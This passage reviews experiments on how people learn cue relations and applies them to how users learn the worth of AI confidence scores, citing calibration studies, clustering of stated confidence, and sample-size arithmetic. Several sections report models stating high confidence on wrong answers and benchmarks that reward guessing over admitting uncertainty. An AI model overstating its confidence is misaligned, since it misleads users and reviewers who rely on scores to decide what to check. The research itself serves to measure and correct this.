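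Low consistency could also mean that a person is following a rule that the researcher's formula doesn't describe. Brehmer (1978) tested this by comparing how consistently 48 undergraduates followed the fitted rule with how similar their answers were when the same cues were repeated. The two measures agreed closely, so the students were giving different answers to the same cue. They were just as inconsistent on a part of the cue range where they had not trained, which suggests that they weren't just misremembering particular answers. They were also less consistent when the task was less predictable. A weak cue therefore limits achievement both through the random error in the outcomes and through the inconsistency it encourages.

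Practice helps a little. In three experiments with 72 undergraduates, Brehmer and Svensson (1976) found that people got somewhat better at using a nonlinear rule with practice. The improvement did not come from feedback or from learning particular pairs of cues and answers. Brehmer later described most of the improvement from such training as a warm-up effect. In five more experiments with 100 undergraduates, published in 1979, he found that practice made people's use of nonlinear rules less erratic but did not change the systematic part of their predictions.

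People also have to find the right numbers for a rule, such as how steep a line should be. Brehmer (1976) tested this with 16 undergraduates, using the same four shapes and a cue that correlated either .98 or .56 with the criterion. Holzworth reports that the students estimated the mean and spread of the criterion about equally well for straight and curved relations. But with the weaker cue, their slopes were too steep.

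This could happen if people make their predictions as spread out as the outcomes. Suppose the cue and outcome both have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at .56. For a cue 20 points above average, the best prediction is about 11 points above average, because much of the variation in the outcomes is random. A person who matches the spread of the outcomes would predict 20 points above average. With a correlation of .98, the two predictions are almost the same. When the cue was that strong, the students' slopes were about equally accurate for all four shapes.

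Surprisingly, when the cue was weaker, the slopes were more accurate for the U-shaped rules than for the straight lines. Perhaps students who were unsure of the bend made it shallower, and so closer to the best curve. With 16 students and eight conditions, the difference may not be reliable. But the experiment gives no reason to think that people do badly with U-shaped rules because they can't find the right numbers.

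### When seeing the answers makes predictions worse

Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) gave 30 undergraduates a multiple-cue task with outcome feedback, information about the task's properties, or both. According to Holzworth, the students did not need outcome feedback to improve, and it impeded their performance.

A person who already knows the rule can do worse after seeing correct answers if she reacts to the random error in them. If a cue correlates .80 with the criterion, the best possible achievement is .80. If she adjusts each prediction by half the amount by which the last correct answer differed from the rule's prediction, her achievement falls to .75. If she adjusts by the whole amount, it falls to .64. Her achievement falls even though she still knows the rule, because each adjustment adds random error from the last trial to her next answer.

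Several studies found that outcome feedback lowers consistency. In a 1976 experiment by Holzworth and Doherty, students' consistency rose sharply, and their achievement also rose, when they were no longer shown the correct answers and instead saw either statistics about the task and their own judgements or the rule's prediction for each trial. Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) also found lower consistency with outcome feedback in a study of 160 undergraduates.

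A higher Rs doesn't always mean steadier answers, though. Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) stopped giving feedback to 96 high school students who had been learning from a single cue. The correlation between the cue and the students' predictions went up because the lines relating the two became steeper. A steeper line raises the correlation even if the random variation in the answers stays the same, and it can move predictions further from the correct values.

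Howson's 1977 dissertation suggests that the problem is noise in the feedback. Everyone began with complete instructions about the task. Those who then got "probabilistic" feedback did worse than those who got none, while those who got "calculated" feedback, presumably the answer the rule gives without random error, did best. People who went from no feedback to probabilistic feedback thought they were becoming more accurate when they were getting worse.

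People may react to random error because they won't accept that some mistakes are unavoidable. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave 268 undergraduates a rule that was right 70% of the time. Students did best if the experimenters warned them against abandoning the rule or offered them no money for being right. The other students changed strategy more often after a mistake. Students did no better when told that 70% was about as well as anyone could do than when encouraged to beat the rule.

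Brehmer and Kuylenstierna found something similar in 1976. They told some of their 32 undergraduates how large an error to expect from the best strategy, and these students did worse than the rest. In several other experiments, Brehmer and his colleagues told people that the relation was only probabilistic, and this made no difference. So telling people that they will sometimes be wrong, without telling them what the relation looks like, does little to improve their predictions.

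### Telling people what the relation looks like

Steinmann (1976) taught 24 undergraduates three tasks with three cues each. In the easiest task, all three relations were rising lines. In the next, all three were inverted U's. The hardest had a falling line, an inverted U and a U, so someone who expected rising lines would have been wrong about every cue. All the students received statistical information about the task, and some also received statistics about their own predictions. Holzworth reports that the students performed very well on all three tasks, which Steinmann had not expected.

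The extra statistics about their own predictions made no difference. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor also found that people benefit from information about the task rather than about their own judgements.

*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) describes a study that Hammond reported in 1971, in which the relations were essentially nonlinear. People improved when they got graphs or verbal descriptions, but not when they got information based on correlation coefficients. This makes sense for a U-shaped relation, because a symmetrical U has a correlation of zero, the same as a useless cue.

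Steinmann's experiment had no group that learned only from outcomes, so it doesn't show how much the task information helped. In another experiment, from 1974, Steinmann included such a group and found that task information improved both knowledge and consistency, but the outcome-only group had just four students.

A larger study by Hoffman, Earle and Slovic (1981) supports this. In it, 182 people predicted a number, the criterion, from three cues. Holzworth reports that outcome feedback did not teach them nonlinear relations, even when they chose the cue values themselves or saw them in a systematic order. They learned effectively from computer displays that showed both the relations in the task and the relations in their own predictions. They also learned when they could adjust the cues and hear the criterion as a tone that rose and fell in pitch. They could then hear where the criterion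 stopped rising and began to fall, without being given a description of the relation.

Telling people about the relations also helps when those relations are negative. Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt (1978) gave 60 students a task with two negative cues, the kind of task in which Schmitt and Dudycha's students had learned little or nothing. Students did better the more detail they got about the relations, and with thorough instructions they could use a negative rule immediately.

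Labels can make this information unnecessary. Adelman (1981) found that people did better with task information than with outcome feedback when the content of the task gave no hint about the relations, even if the criterion was perfectly predictable. When the content suggested the correct relations, people did just as well with outcome feedback as with task information.

### Steinmann's students and Brehmer's

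Steinmann's students did very well with U-shaped relations once they had information about them, whereas Brehmer's students applied such rules badly even when they knew them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brehmer found that people used U-shaped rules less well than straight-line ones, while Steinmann's result concerns how well students performed overall. Students can do very well with an inverted U and still do slightly better with a straight line.

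The information also served a different purpose in the two sets of experiments. A student who has to find three unfamiliar rules can gain a lot from a description of them. Brehmer and Svensson were training people to use a rule, so a description could add less. Feedback about the task and people's own judgements helped in many other studies, and this difference would explain why Brehmer and Svensson found it no better than ordinary outcome feedback.

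Two experiments from Brehmer's group support this reading. Lindberg and Brehmer (1977) gave 32 undergraduates a task with one linear and one quadratic relation. Some could see the distribution of outcomes for each combination of cues, including the average, and some could choose which combinations to get feedback on. Holzworth reports that students who could do both used the best possible rules, but did not apply them with perfect consistency.

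In the other experiment, which Andersson and Brehmer reported in 1978, some people learned from a teacher who knew the task and others learned alone from outcomes. Having a teacher helped very little on a linear task but a lot on a nonlinear one, much as Earle had found with pairs of students. But learners took longer to approach their teacher's level on the nonlinear task. So describing a curve to someone helps a lot, but they still need time to learn to use it.

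Steinmann's result is the less certain of the two, because it comes from only 24 students. Experiments by Hoffman and colleagues and by Sniezek and colleagues also support the broader conclusion that people can use U-shaped and falling relations far better than they can discover them.

### Which way a cue points

Extra information no longer seemed to help when cues had only two values. Castellan had 972 students at Indiana University look at a square or a triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars and predict whether a left or right arrow would follow. They made 300 predictions and saw the correct answer each time. Every 10 or 20 trials, most of them also saw a message with their percentage of correct answers, the weight each cue deserved, the weight they were giving it, or both weights. None of these messages made the students more accurate.

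The weights may have left out what the students most needed to know, which was the direction of each cue's relation to the outcome. In the instructions, Castellan explained that a weight of 0 meant a cue was useless and a weight of 1 meant it would always lead to a correct prediction. A student who learned that shape had a weight of .6 would know that shape was worth attending to, but not whether a square made the left arrow more or less likely.

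Three experiments in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) support this explanation. Feedback did help with two-valued cues if people could use it to work out each cue's direction, meaning which value went with which outcome. This would also explain why extra information had usually helped with numerical cues, because a correlation of, say, −.60 between a cue and the outcome gives both the direction and the strength of the relation.

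Once people in these experiments knew the direction of each cue's relation to the outcome, they appeared to use a linear strategy, although the task was nonlinear. A cue with two values can't have a curved relation to the outcome, so the nonlinearity must have been in how the cues combined. For example, one cue might matter only when another is present. A linear strategy misses this because it just adds up the separate effect of each cue.

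Knowing a cue's direction is enough when the relation is a straight line, but it can mislead people when the relation is a curve. Someone who hears only that higher is better will do well on the rising side of an inverted U and badly on the falling side. Similarly, users who are warned only that an AI is miscalibrated don't learn at which confidence levels it is less accurate than it appears.

### Judging the chance of winning

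In most of these experiments, people predicted a number or chose between two events. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *Learning from experience in nonlinear environments*, asked people to estimate the probability of succeeding in a competition. To do this well, people had to combine the information nonlinearly.

The table gives a simple example of why competitions are nonlinear. It assumes that the most skilled competitor always wins and that rivals come at random from the same population.

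| Competitor's skill | 1 rival | 2 rivals | 5 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 50% of people | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Better than 80% of people | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| Better than 90% of people | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |

Going from the 80% row to the 90% row adds 10 percentage points against one rival but 26 against five. Someone who assumes skill and the number of rivals each change the chance by a fixed amount will make large errors.

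Soyer and Hogarth gave participants immediate, accurate feedback. After each estimate, some participants found out whether the competitor had won, where the competitor had ranked, or both. Soyer and Hogarth found no evidence that these participants learned from the feedback. Others saw the correct probability and learned a little, and a group that also had a memory aid did substantially better. When the task called for a linear combination instead, people learned to make more accurate estimates.

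Random error can't fully explain people's difficulty, because the correct probabilities contained none. The success of the memory aid suggests that people also struggled to keep earlier cases in mind and compare them.

Memory aids helped less in an experiment by Kuylenstierna and Brehmer (1981), in which 32 high school students learned from a single cue with noisy outcomes. Holzworth reports that the aids improved performance somewhat, but the students didn't realise that a straight line was the best rule and tried more complicated ones to account for the random changes in the answers. A record of past trials may be most useful when it contains the correct probabilities, because every difference between cases then reflects the rule.

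When nobody knows the correct probabilities, averages of past outcomes are a practical substitute. Sniezek and Reeves (1986) had 64 undergraduates make 150 predictions from a single cue. On some trials the students could also see the average past outcome for that cue value, and this made their predictions much more accurate. Their predictions clustered around the average but didn't simply repeat it.

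In a study of 84 undergraduates, Sniezek (1988) found that seeing the average outcome, or the range containing the middle half of past outcomes, made people more accurate and more consistent. Seeing one randomly chosen past case made them less accurate and less consistent, although it improved the weight they gave the cue. For an AI's confidence score, the equivalent of the average outcome is the share of past answers at that confidence level that were right.

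## The shape of AI confidence curves and how many outcomes reveal it

Researchers who have an answer key can measure that share directly by testing an AI on many questions. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that calibration curves differ greatly between models, and between tasks for the same model. Some stay close to the ideal rising line, and others are nearly flat at high confidence. Often the AI displays almost the same score every time, so there is hardly a curve to draw.

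### Two models, the same questions

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol when the folder held only relevant documents.

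| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | GPT-5.6-sol: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 1 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 80% | 0 | – |
| 80–89 | 20 | 65% | 0 | – |
| 90–100 | 97 | 95% | 123 | 83% |

GPT-5.6-sol's curve is a single point, with an average confidence of 98.5 and about five in six answers right. A user could learn this accuracy rate from experience, but the score would not help her decide which answers to doubt. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the model gave five answers a score below 90 and only one was right, so its rare low scores may be worth noticing.

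Fable 5 was well calibrated at the highest confidence levels and overconfident just below them. Answers in the 80–89 group had an average confidence of 86, but only 65% were right. With the irrelevant documents added, 65% of the 26 answers in this group were right. If the true accuracy were 86%, seven or more errors in 20 independent answers would happen only about 1% of the time. But each question came up three times, so the answers weren't independent, and a few hard questions could have caused the low accuracy.

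The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". A more lenient matching rule changed 46 answers from wrong to right across the twelve runs, about four per run. A correction of that size would leave most of GPT-5.6-sol's gap but could remove much of a dip that depends on 20 answers.

### Scores that pile up on a few numbers

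In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence scores from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible scores.

| Model | Most common score | Answers with that score | Answers with one of the three most common scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% |
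| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% |

High accuracy doesn't explain the clustering. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 83% of the answers it scored at 100. Some of the study's accuracy figures look too low, especially for primary-school arithmetic, so the counts are more dependable than the accuracies. Changing the scale didn't spread the scores out. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the scores clustered even more tightly near the top. Scores on a scale from 0 to 20 did separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

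Confidence scores sometimes cluster below the top of the scale. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts and reported their confidence in each score. About 30% of the confidence scores were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95.

A model's confidence scores can also form two clusters. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores were either close to 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, or between 80% and 100%. Slovic's students learned a falling line more easily when he removed the middle cue values, so two clusters might help users learn whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence, but users couldn't learn the shape of the curve in between. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, used the whole range,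 and its accuracy rose with its scores.

The language model that Apple builds into its devices is at the other extreme. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), its average stated confidence was about 99, yet 68% of its answers to factual questions were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80. A right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one 47% of the time, counting ties as half, which is slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

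### Confidence from output probabilities

So far, the models have written their confidence scores as part of their answers. Developers can also calculate confidence from a model's output probabilities. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the model answers C to a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigned to the token "C" can serve as the confidence score.

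Research on this kind of confidence started with image classifiers. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), Guo and colleagues found that the classifiers of 2017 were systematically overconfident. Hekler and colleagues tested newer classifiers and found that they tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of images. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86% of images correctly, but its confidence was off by about 9 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too low. A simple rescaling cut the error to less than 2 points, but on badly distorted images, rescaling could make the scores worse.

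With longer answers, the probability of one token is not enough to measure a model's confidence, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore had each model answer the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 70% of the answers meant "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris was 70%.

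By this measure, base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this is because training removes errors that are easy to correct. If a model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it can predict its training text better by lowering that probability. This works only if the model can anticipate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. That is hard when it reasons step by step, and base models that did so were not reliably calibrated.

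Most people use models that were further trained to follow instructions, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that this training disrupts calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how developers score models. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing.

Output probabilities are sometimes closer to a model's actual accuracy than its stated confidence is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on difficult questions with ten options, which the models answered correctly 16% to 29% of the time. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The output probabilities were also too high, but 25 to 60 points lower than stated confidence.

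Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for GPT-4o and two Llama models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than their output probabilities, which tended to be higher. The models had reasoned step by step before answering, which probably explains the result. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

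### A small calibration error can hide a useless score

Researchers often summarise a curve by its expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group answers by displayed confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of answers. An AI that is right 80% of the time and always displays 80% has an error of zero, but its confidence scores can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

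Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something close to this in a two-billion-parameter model that was right about 80% of the time. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of .07, but took only eight values over 10,705 answers and was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The average output probability had a larger calibration error, .11, but was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 80% of the time.

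The output probability worked that well only when Alves and Vermeersch averaged it over the answer alone. When they included the surrounding text, the figure fell from 80% to 64%. They tested only one model, and about 98% of the questions were of one type, in which the answer appears in a given passage.

For a user who learns from outcomes, the output probability would be the better cue despite its larger error. She can learn from experience that answers scored 90% are right 80% of the time, but she can't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones by their scores if both get the same scores.

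### Easy questions and hard ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% right. They were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on the easiest ones, a pattern that psychologists had already found in people.

One of the six sets isolated the effect of difficulty. The models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age the person had already reached, then rated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from official life tables.

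| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| 20 years | 81% | 92% |

Here the overconfidence is at the low end, and accuracy rises more steeply than confidence, which is the opposite of a flat top. The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Across the questions, the correlation between confidence and the true chance was .94 for models that reason before answering, but only .48 for the others.

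In Sánchez's tests, similar confidence scores went with very different accuracy. On a quiz about reading charts, Fable 5's average confidence was 89, and it was right 97% of the time. On the financial documents, answers with an average confidence of 86 were right 65% of the time. A user who had learned from the chart quiz what a score in the high 80s means would expect far more of those answers to be right.

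Other studies also find that calibration depends on the task. *BAS* (2026) reports almost no calibration error for large models on multiple-choice medical questions, but severe overconfidence on harder tasks. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly calibrated on factual questions, but after several turns of conversation about technical questions, it was about 95% confident and 80% right. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of their question types, including questions that only someone who had been in a particular place could answer.

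A user who gives an AI different kinds of tasks sees a mixture of their confidence curves. If she starts asking harder questions, the AI's accuracy at each confidence score can fall even if the AI hasn't changed.

### Curves that flatten or fall

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The table shows the share of answers that were correct above each of three confidence levels. Each column includes the answers in the columns to its right.

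| Model | Above 70% | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% | 76% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2 | 74% | 70% | 69% |

Accuracy rises with confidence for DeepSeek and Claude, barely changes for GPT-5.2 and Qwen, and falls slightly for Kimi. Kimi gave fewer than 100 answers with more than 90% confidence, so its fall could easily be due to chance. The curves for GPT-5.2 and Qwen are flat at the top, where a user would most want the score to be useful.

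The curves look far worse in another of Nel's tables, where GPT-5.2 is right on only 34% of its most confident answers. This is probably due to confusion over what the scores meant. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", so a confident "no" should have scored near zero. But GPT-5.2 gave only one score below 50 in 300 questions, which suggests that it was reporting its confidence in whichever answer it chose. People who see a displayed "95%" could also confuse these two meanings.

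Clear reversals are harder to find. The 47% for Apple's model means that its wrong answers had slightly higher confidence scores than its right ones, and *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* reports the same figure for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. Both results are so close to 50% that the scores are better described as uninformative than reversed. Even so, a user of either model would be wrong to assume that higher confidence meant higher accuracy.

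### A flat top, worked through

The following example is invented. An AI is perfectly calibrated up to 70%, after which its accuracy levels off at 80%.

| Displayed confidence | Actual accuracy | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 78% | 73% |
| 90% | 80% | 79% |
| 100% | 80% | 85% |

The best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.62 points of accuracy for each point of displayed confidence. Its predictions correlate .94 with the actual accuracy and are off by only 3 points on average. But at 100% displayed confidence, the AI is right 80% of the time, while a user who had learned the line would expect 85% and one who takes the scores at face value would expect 100%.

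If she relied on the line, she would also check answers at 90% confidence before answers at 100%, although both are equally likely to be wrong.

How much this matters depends on how often each score comes up. Suppose that out of 100 answers, the AI displays 100% on fifty, 90% on thirty, 80% on six, 70% on six, 60% on four and 50% on four. About 23 of the answers will be wrong, and 16 of those errors will be among the eighty answers at 90% or 100%, where she can't use the score to find them. Even if she knows the curve perfectly, her achievement is only .17, compared with .25 if the AI displayed all six scores equally often.

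One advantage of clustering is that after 100 answers, she has seen eighty from the flat part of the curve and can estimate its height fairly well. She can't easily learn the rest of the curve's shape, because she has seen only four answers at 50% and four at 60%.

### How many answers a user has to check

Suppose an AI displays 95% on a large set of answers and is really right 85% of the time. A user checks some of them and counts the errors. She wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an AI that really is right 95% of the time, and an 80% chance of catching one that is right only 85% of the time. The usual formula, which approximates the number of errors by a bell curve, gives

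n = [(1.645 × √(.95 × .05) + .84 × √(.85 × .15)) / (.95 − .85)]² ≈ 44

The numbers 1.645 and .84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

In 44 answers, she should expect about two errors if the AI is right 95% of the time and between six and seven if it is right 85% of the time. Because errors come in whole numbers, the approximation slightly underestimates how many answers she needs. If she treats five or more errors as too many, she will catch the overconfident AI 81% of the time, but she will have a nearly 7% chance of wrongly calling a well-calibrated AI overconfident. By an exact calculation, she needs 52 answers and should treat six or more errors as too many.

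The number depends mostly on the size of the gap. These figures use the same approximation.

| Accuracy the user expects | Actual accuracy | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 44 |
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 95% | 90% | 150 |
| 85% | 80% | 342 |

Large gaps between confidence and accuracy show up after far fewer answers. One error disproves a displayed confidence of 100%, and an AI that is right 80% of the time has an 83% chance of making at least one error in eight answers. By an exact calculation, about 17 independent answers would be enough to reveal the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence of 98.5 and its accuracy of 83%.

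Finding the shape of a curve takes far more evidence than finding that one score is too high. In the invented example, the best-fitting straight line rises from 79% to 85% between the top two scores, while the true curve stays flat. A user would have to check about 500 answers at each of those scores to tell a rise of that size from no rise, with the same error rates. People who are slow to notice that the curve is flat at the top may therefore have too little evidence, rather than being bad at using it.

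These calculations also assume a user who keeps a perfect count and tests only one suspicion. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that without help, only about a quarter of people noticed that an AI with an average confidence of 80% was right 70% of the time. Even a user who kept a perfect count would need to check roughly 109 answers to establish that gap.

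### The answers nobody checks

A user who checks one answer in ten has to receive 440 answers marked 95% confident before she has checked 44 of them. If the AI displays 95% on 42% of its answers, as GPT-5.2 did in Dai and Wang's tests, she has to receive about 1,050 answers in total.

She may also check the confident answers least, since a confidence score is supposed to show which answers need checking. Some systems are designed to work this way. Alves and Vermeersch propose one in which software acts on every answer with a score above a threshold and sends only the rest to a person. The reviewers then get no feedback on the answers above the threshold, where a curve with a flat top goes wrong.

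In the invented example, a user who checks only answers with scores of 70% or less will find the AI perfectly calibrated. If she extends that pattern to higher scores, as most of the students in DeLosh and colleagues' experiment did with the relations they had learned, she will expect answers with a score of 100% to always be right. Nothing she has seen contradicts this, and checking more answers in the same range will only make her more certain.

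Her assumptions about unchecked answers also affect her estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI displays 95% confidence on 1,000 answers and 850 of them are right. She checks 100 at random and finds 15 errors. If she counts the other 900 as right because nothing seemed to go wrong, she will estimate its accuracy at 98.5%. The AI will then look underconfident, although it is overconfident by 10 points.

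Checking only answers that look suspicious creates the opposite error. Suppose the AI is right on 950 of the 1,000 answers. She is good at spotting mistakes, so she checks 25 of the 50 wrong answers but only 38 of the 950 right ones. About 60% of the 63 answers she checks are right, so a well-calibrated AI looks very overconfident.

She can avoid both errors by checking a random sample of the confident answers and judging the AI's accuracy from that sample alone. If the AI displays 95% but is right 85% of the time, checking 52 answers, the number from the exact calculation, would be enough, whether the AI has given 1,000 answers at that score or 100,000.

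## Experiments on learning what an AI's confidence score is worth

A user who checks a random sample of answers and counts the errors can work out how often answers with a given confidence score are right. Most users see a score, find out whether the answer was right, and move on without keeping count. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn a good deal this way, in a session that typically took about nine minutes.

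Each of the 200 participants saw one of four AIs. All four were right half the time, so someone who always gave the same response would have scored about 50%. The AIs differed in which confidence scores went with right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often participants correctly judged whether the AI was right.

| Condition | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best cut-off | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
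|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants did best if they accepted answers with scores above the cut-off, or below it in the reversed condition. People in the first three conditions ended up about equally accurate, so overconfidence and underconfidence did no lasting harm. With the overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

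The slow start in the standard condition is surprising, because anyone who accepted answers with scores above 50% would have been right about 97% of the time from the first trial. Scores below 50% may have confused people. The AI was choosing between two colours, so if it was only 30% confident in one, it should have picked the other.

### A line that shifts and tilts

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On this scale 50% is 0, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 27% is −1. If *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is the participant's belief that the answer is right, then

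log-odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × log-odds of *c*

Baseline trust, *b*, moves the whole line up or down, and confidence sensitivity, *w*, is the line's slope. Someone who takes scores at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. Someone with a *w* of 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* trusts high scores less than low ones.

Before any feedback, participants had an average *b* of .60 and an average *w* of .69. They expected an answer shown with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time, and one shown with 90% confidence about 89% of the time.

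After each trial, the model calculates a prediction error, which is 1 minus *v* if the answer was right and 0 minus *v* if it was wrong. Baseline trust changes by this error times a learning rate. Sensitivity changes by the product of the error, the log-odds of the score and a second learning rate. Each learning rate can differ after right and wrong answers.

Suppose the overconfident AI gives a wrong answer with a score of 60%. A participant with the average starting values would have put the chance that the answer was right at about 71%. With the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for this condition, .46 for baseline trust and .05 for sensitivity, her estimate for the next answer scored 60% falls to 63%. Her estimate for answers scored 90% also falls, from 89% to 85%, although the error gave her no direct evidence about them. In Busemeyer and colleagues' associative model, by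 contrast, an error mainly affects predictions for nearby cues.

By trial 50, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three conditions where higher scores meant higher accuracy. The model's predictions matched about 75% of individual judgments.

### People who did not reverse the scores

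In the reversed condition, average sensitivity fell from .59 to −1.2, so participants as a group learned that high scores were a bad sign. But 44% of them were non-learners, whom Li and Steyvers defined as people who got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. Fewer than 15% were non-learners in each of the other conditions.

This fits the slow learning of negative linear relations in the older experiments, but a lack of evidence can't explain it here. A wrong answer with a score of 70% is several hundred times as likely from the reversed AI as from the standard one, so someone who considered both possibilities could have told the two AIs apart after a trial or two.

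If the non-learners were guessing at the end, the learners must have been right about 84% of the time, nearly as often as people in the other conditions. The group's 69% is therefore probably an average of people who had worked out the reversal and people who hadn't, and few of them probably scored close to it.

Both groups started with positive sensitivity, but by trial 50 it averaged −2.15 for learners and .01 for non-learners. The non-learners had apparently stopped treating high scores as a good sign but had not learned that they were a bad one, much like Malmi's students after seeing a perfect negative relation.

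Li and Steyvers trace the difference to learning rates. After a wrong answer, the rate for sensitivity was .50 for learners and .015 for non-learners. After a right answer, it was .14 for learners and .04 for non-learners. The two groups had similar rates for baseline trust. The rates show that non-learners specifically failed to change how they used the score, but they don't explain why, because any model of this kind would give a low learning rate to someone whose responses to the score barely changed.

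The cutoff between learners and non-learners is also imprecise. Someone whose true accuracy is 65% has a 40% chance of getting 12 or fewer out of 20 right and counting as a non-learner, and someone who guesses has a 13% chance of counting as a learner.

A low learning rate could mean that people adjust a little on every trial, or that they usually don't adjust at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, looked at this distinction in data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants found out whether the AI had been right, then rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67% of cases.

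On average, people changed their ratings about half as much as a Bayesian learner would have. When Biswas and colleagues counted only the ratings that changed, people changed them 95% as much as the Bayesian learner. So the apparent steady but overly cautious learning may be a mixture of not changing ratings at all and changing them by about the right amount.

Some people who didn't move the slider may still have changed their minds slightly. If a person's initial belief of 70% carries as much weight as ten observations, one right answer should raise it only to about 73%, and she might not bother to report so small a change. Biswas and colleagues asked about the AI in general rather than particular confidence scores, so their data can't show whether the non-learners in the reversed condition were stuck in the same way.

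### A steep threshold with a reliable top

The overconfident condition seems to show that people can learn to discount an AI whose confidence is too high. The strength of this evidence depends on where on the confidence scale the AI was wrong, which we can work out from how Li and Steyvers generated the scores.

They drew each score from a bell curve on the log-odds scale. The curves for right and wrong answers had means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5. Since right and wrong answers were equally common, the odds that an answer with a given score is right equal the height of the first curve at that score divided by the height of the second. If *x* is the log-odds of the score, *R* and *W* are the two means and *m* is the midpoint between them, then

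log-odds of being right = [(*x* − *W*)² − (*x* − *R*)²] / (2 × 0.5²) = 8 × (*x* − *m*)

A perfectly calibrated AI would have a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 0 on this scale. This AI's slope is 8, so its accuracy rises from almost 0% to almost 100% within a narrow band of scores. For the overconfident AI, *R* is 2, *W* is 0 and *m* is 1. The table compares its accuracy at each score with participants' beliefs. Those beliefs are calculated from the average values of *b* and *w*, with *w* taken as 2.8 at trial 50.

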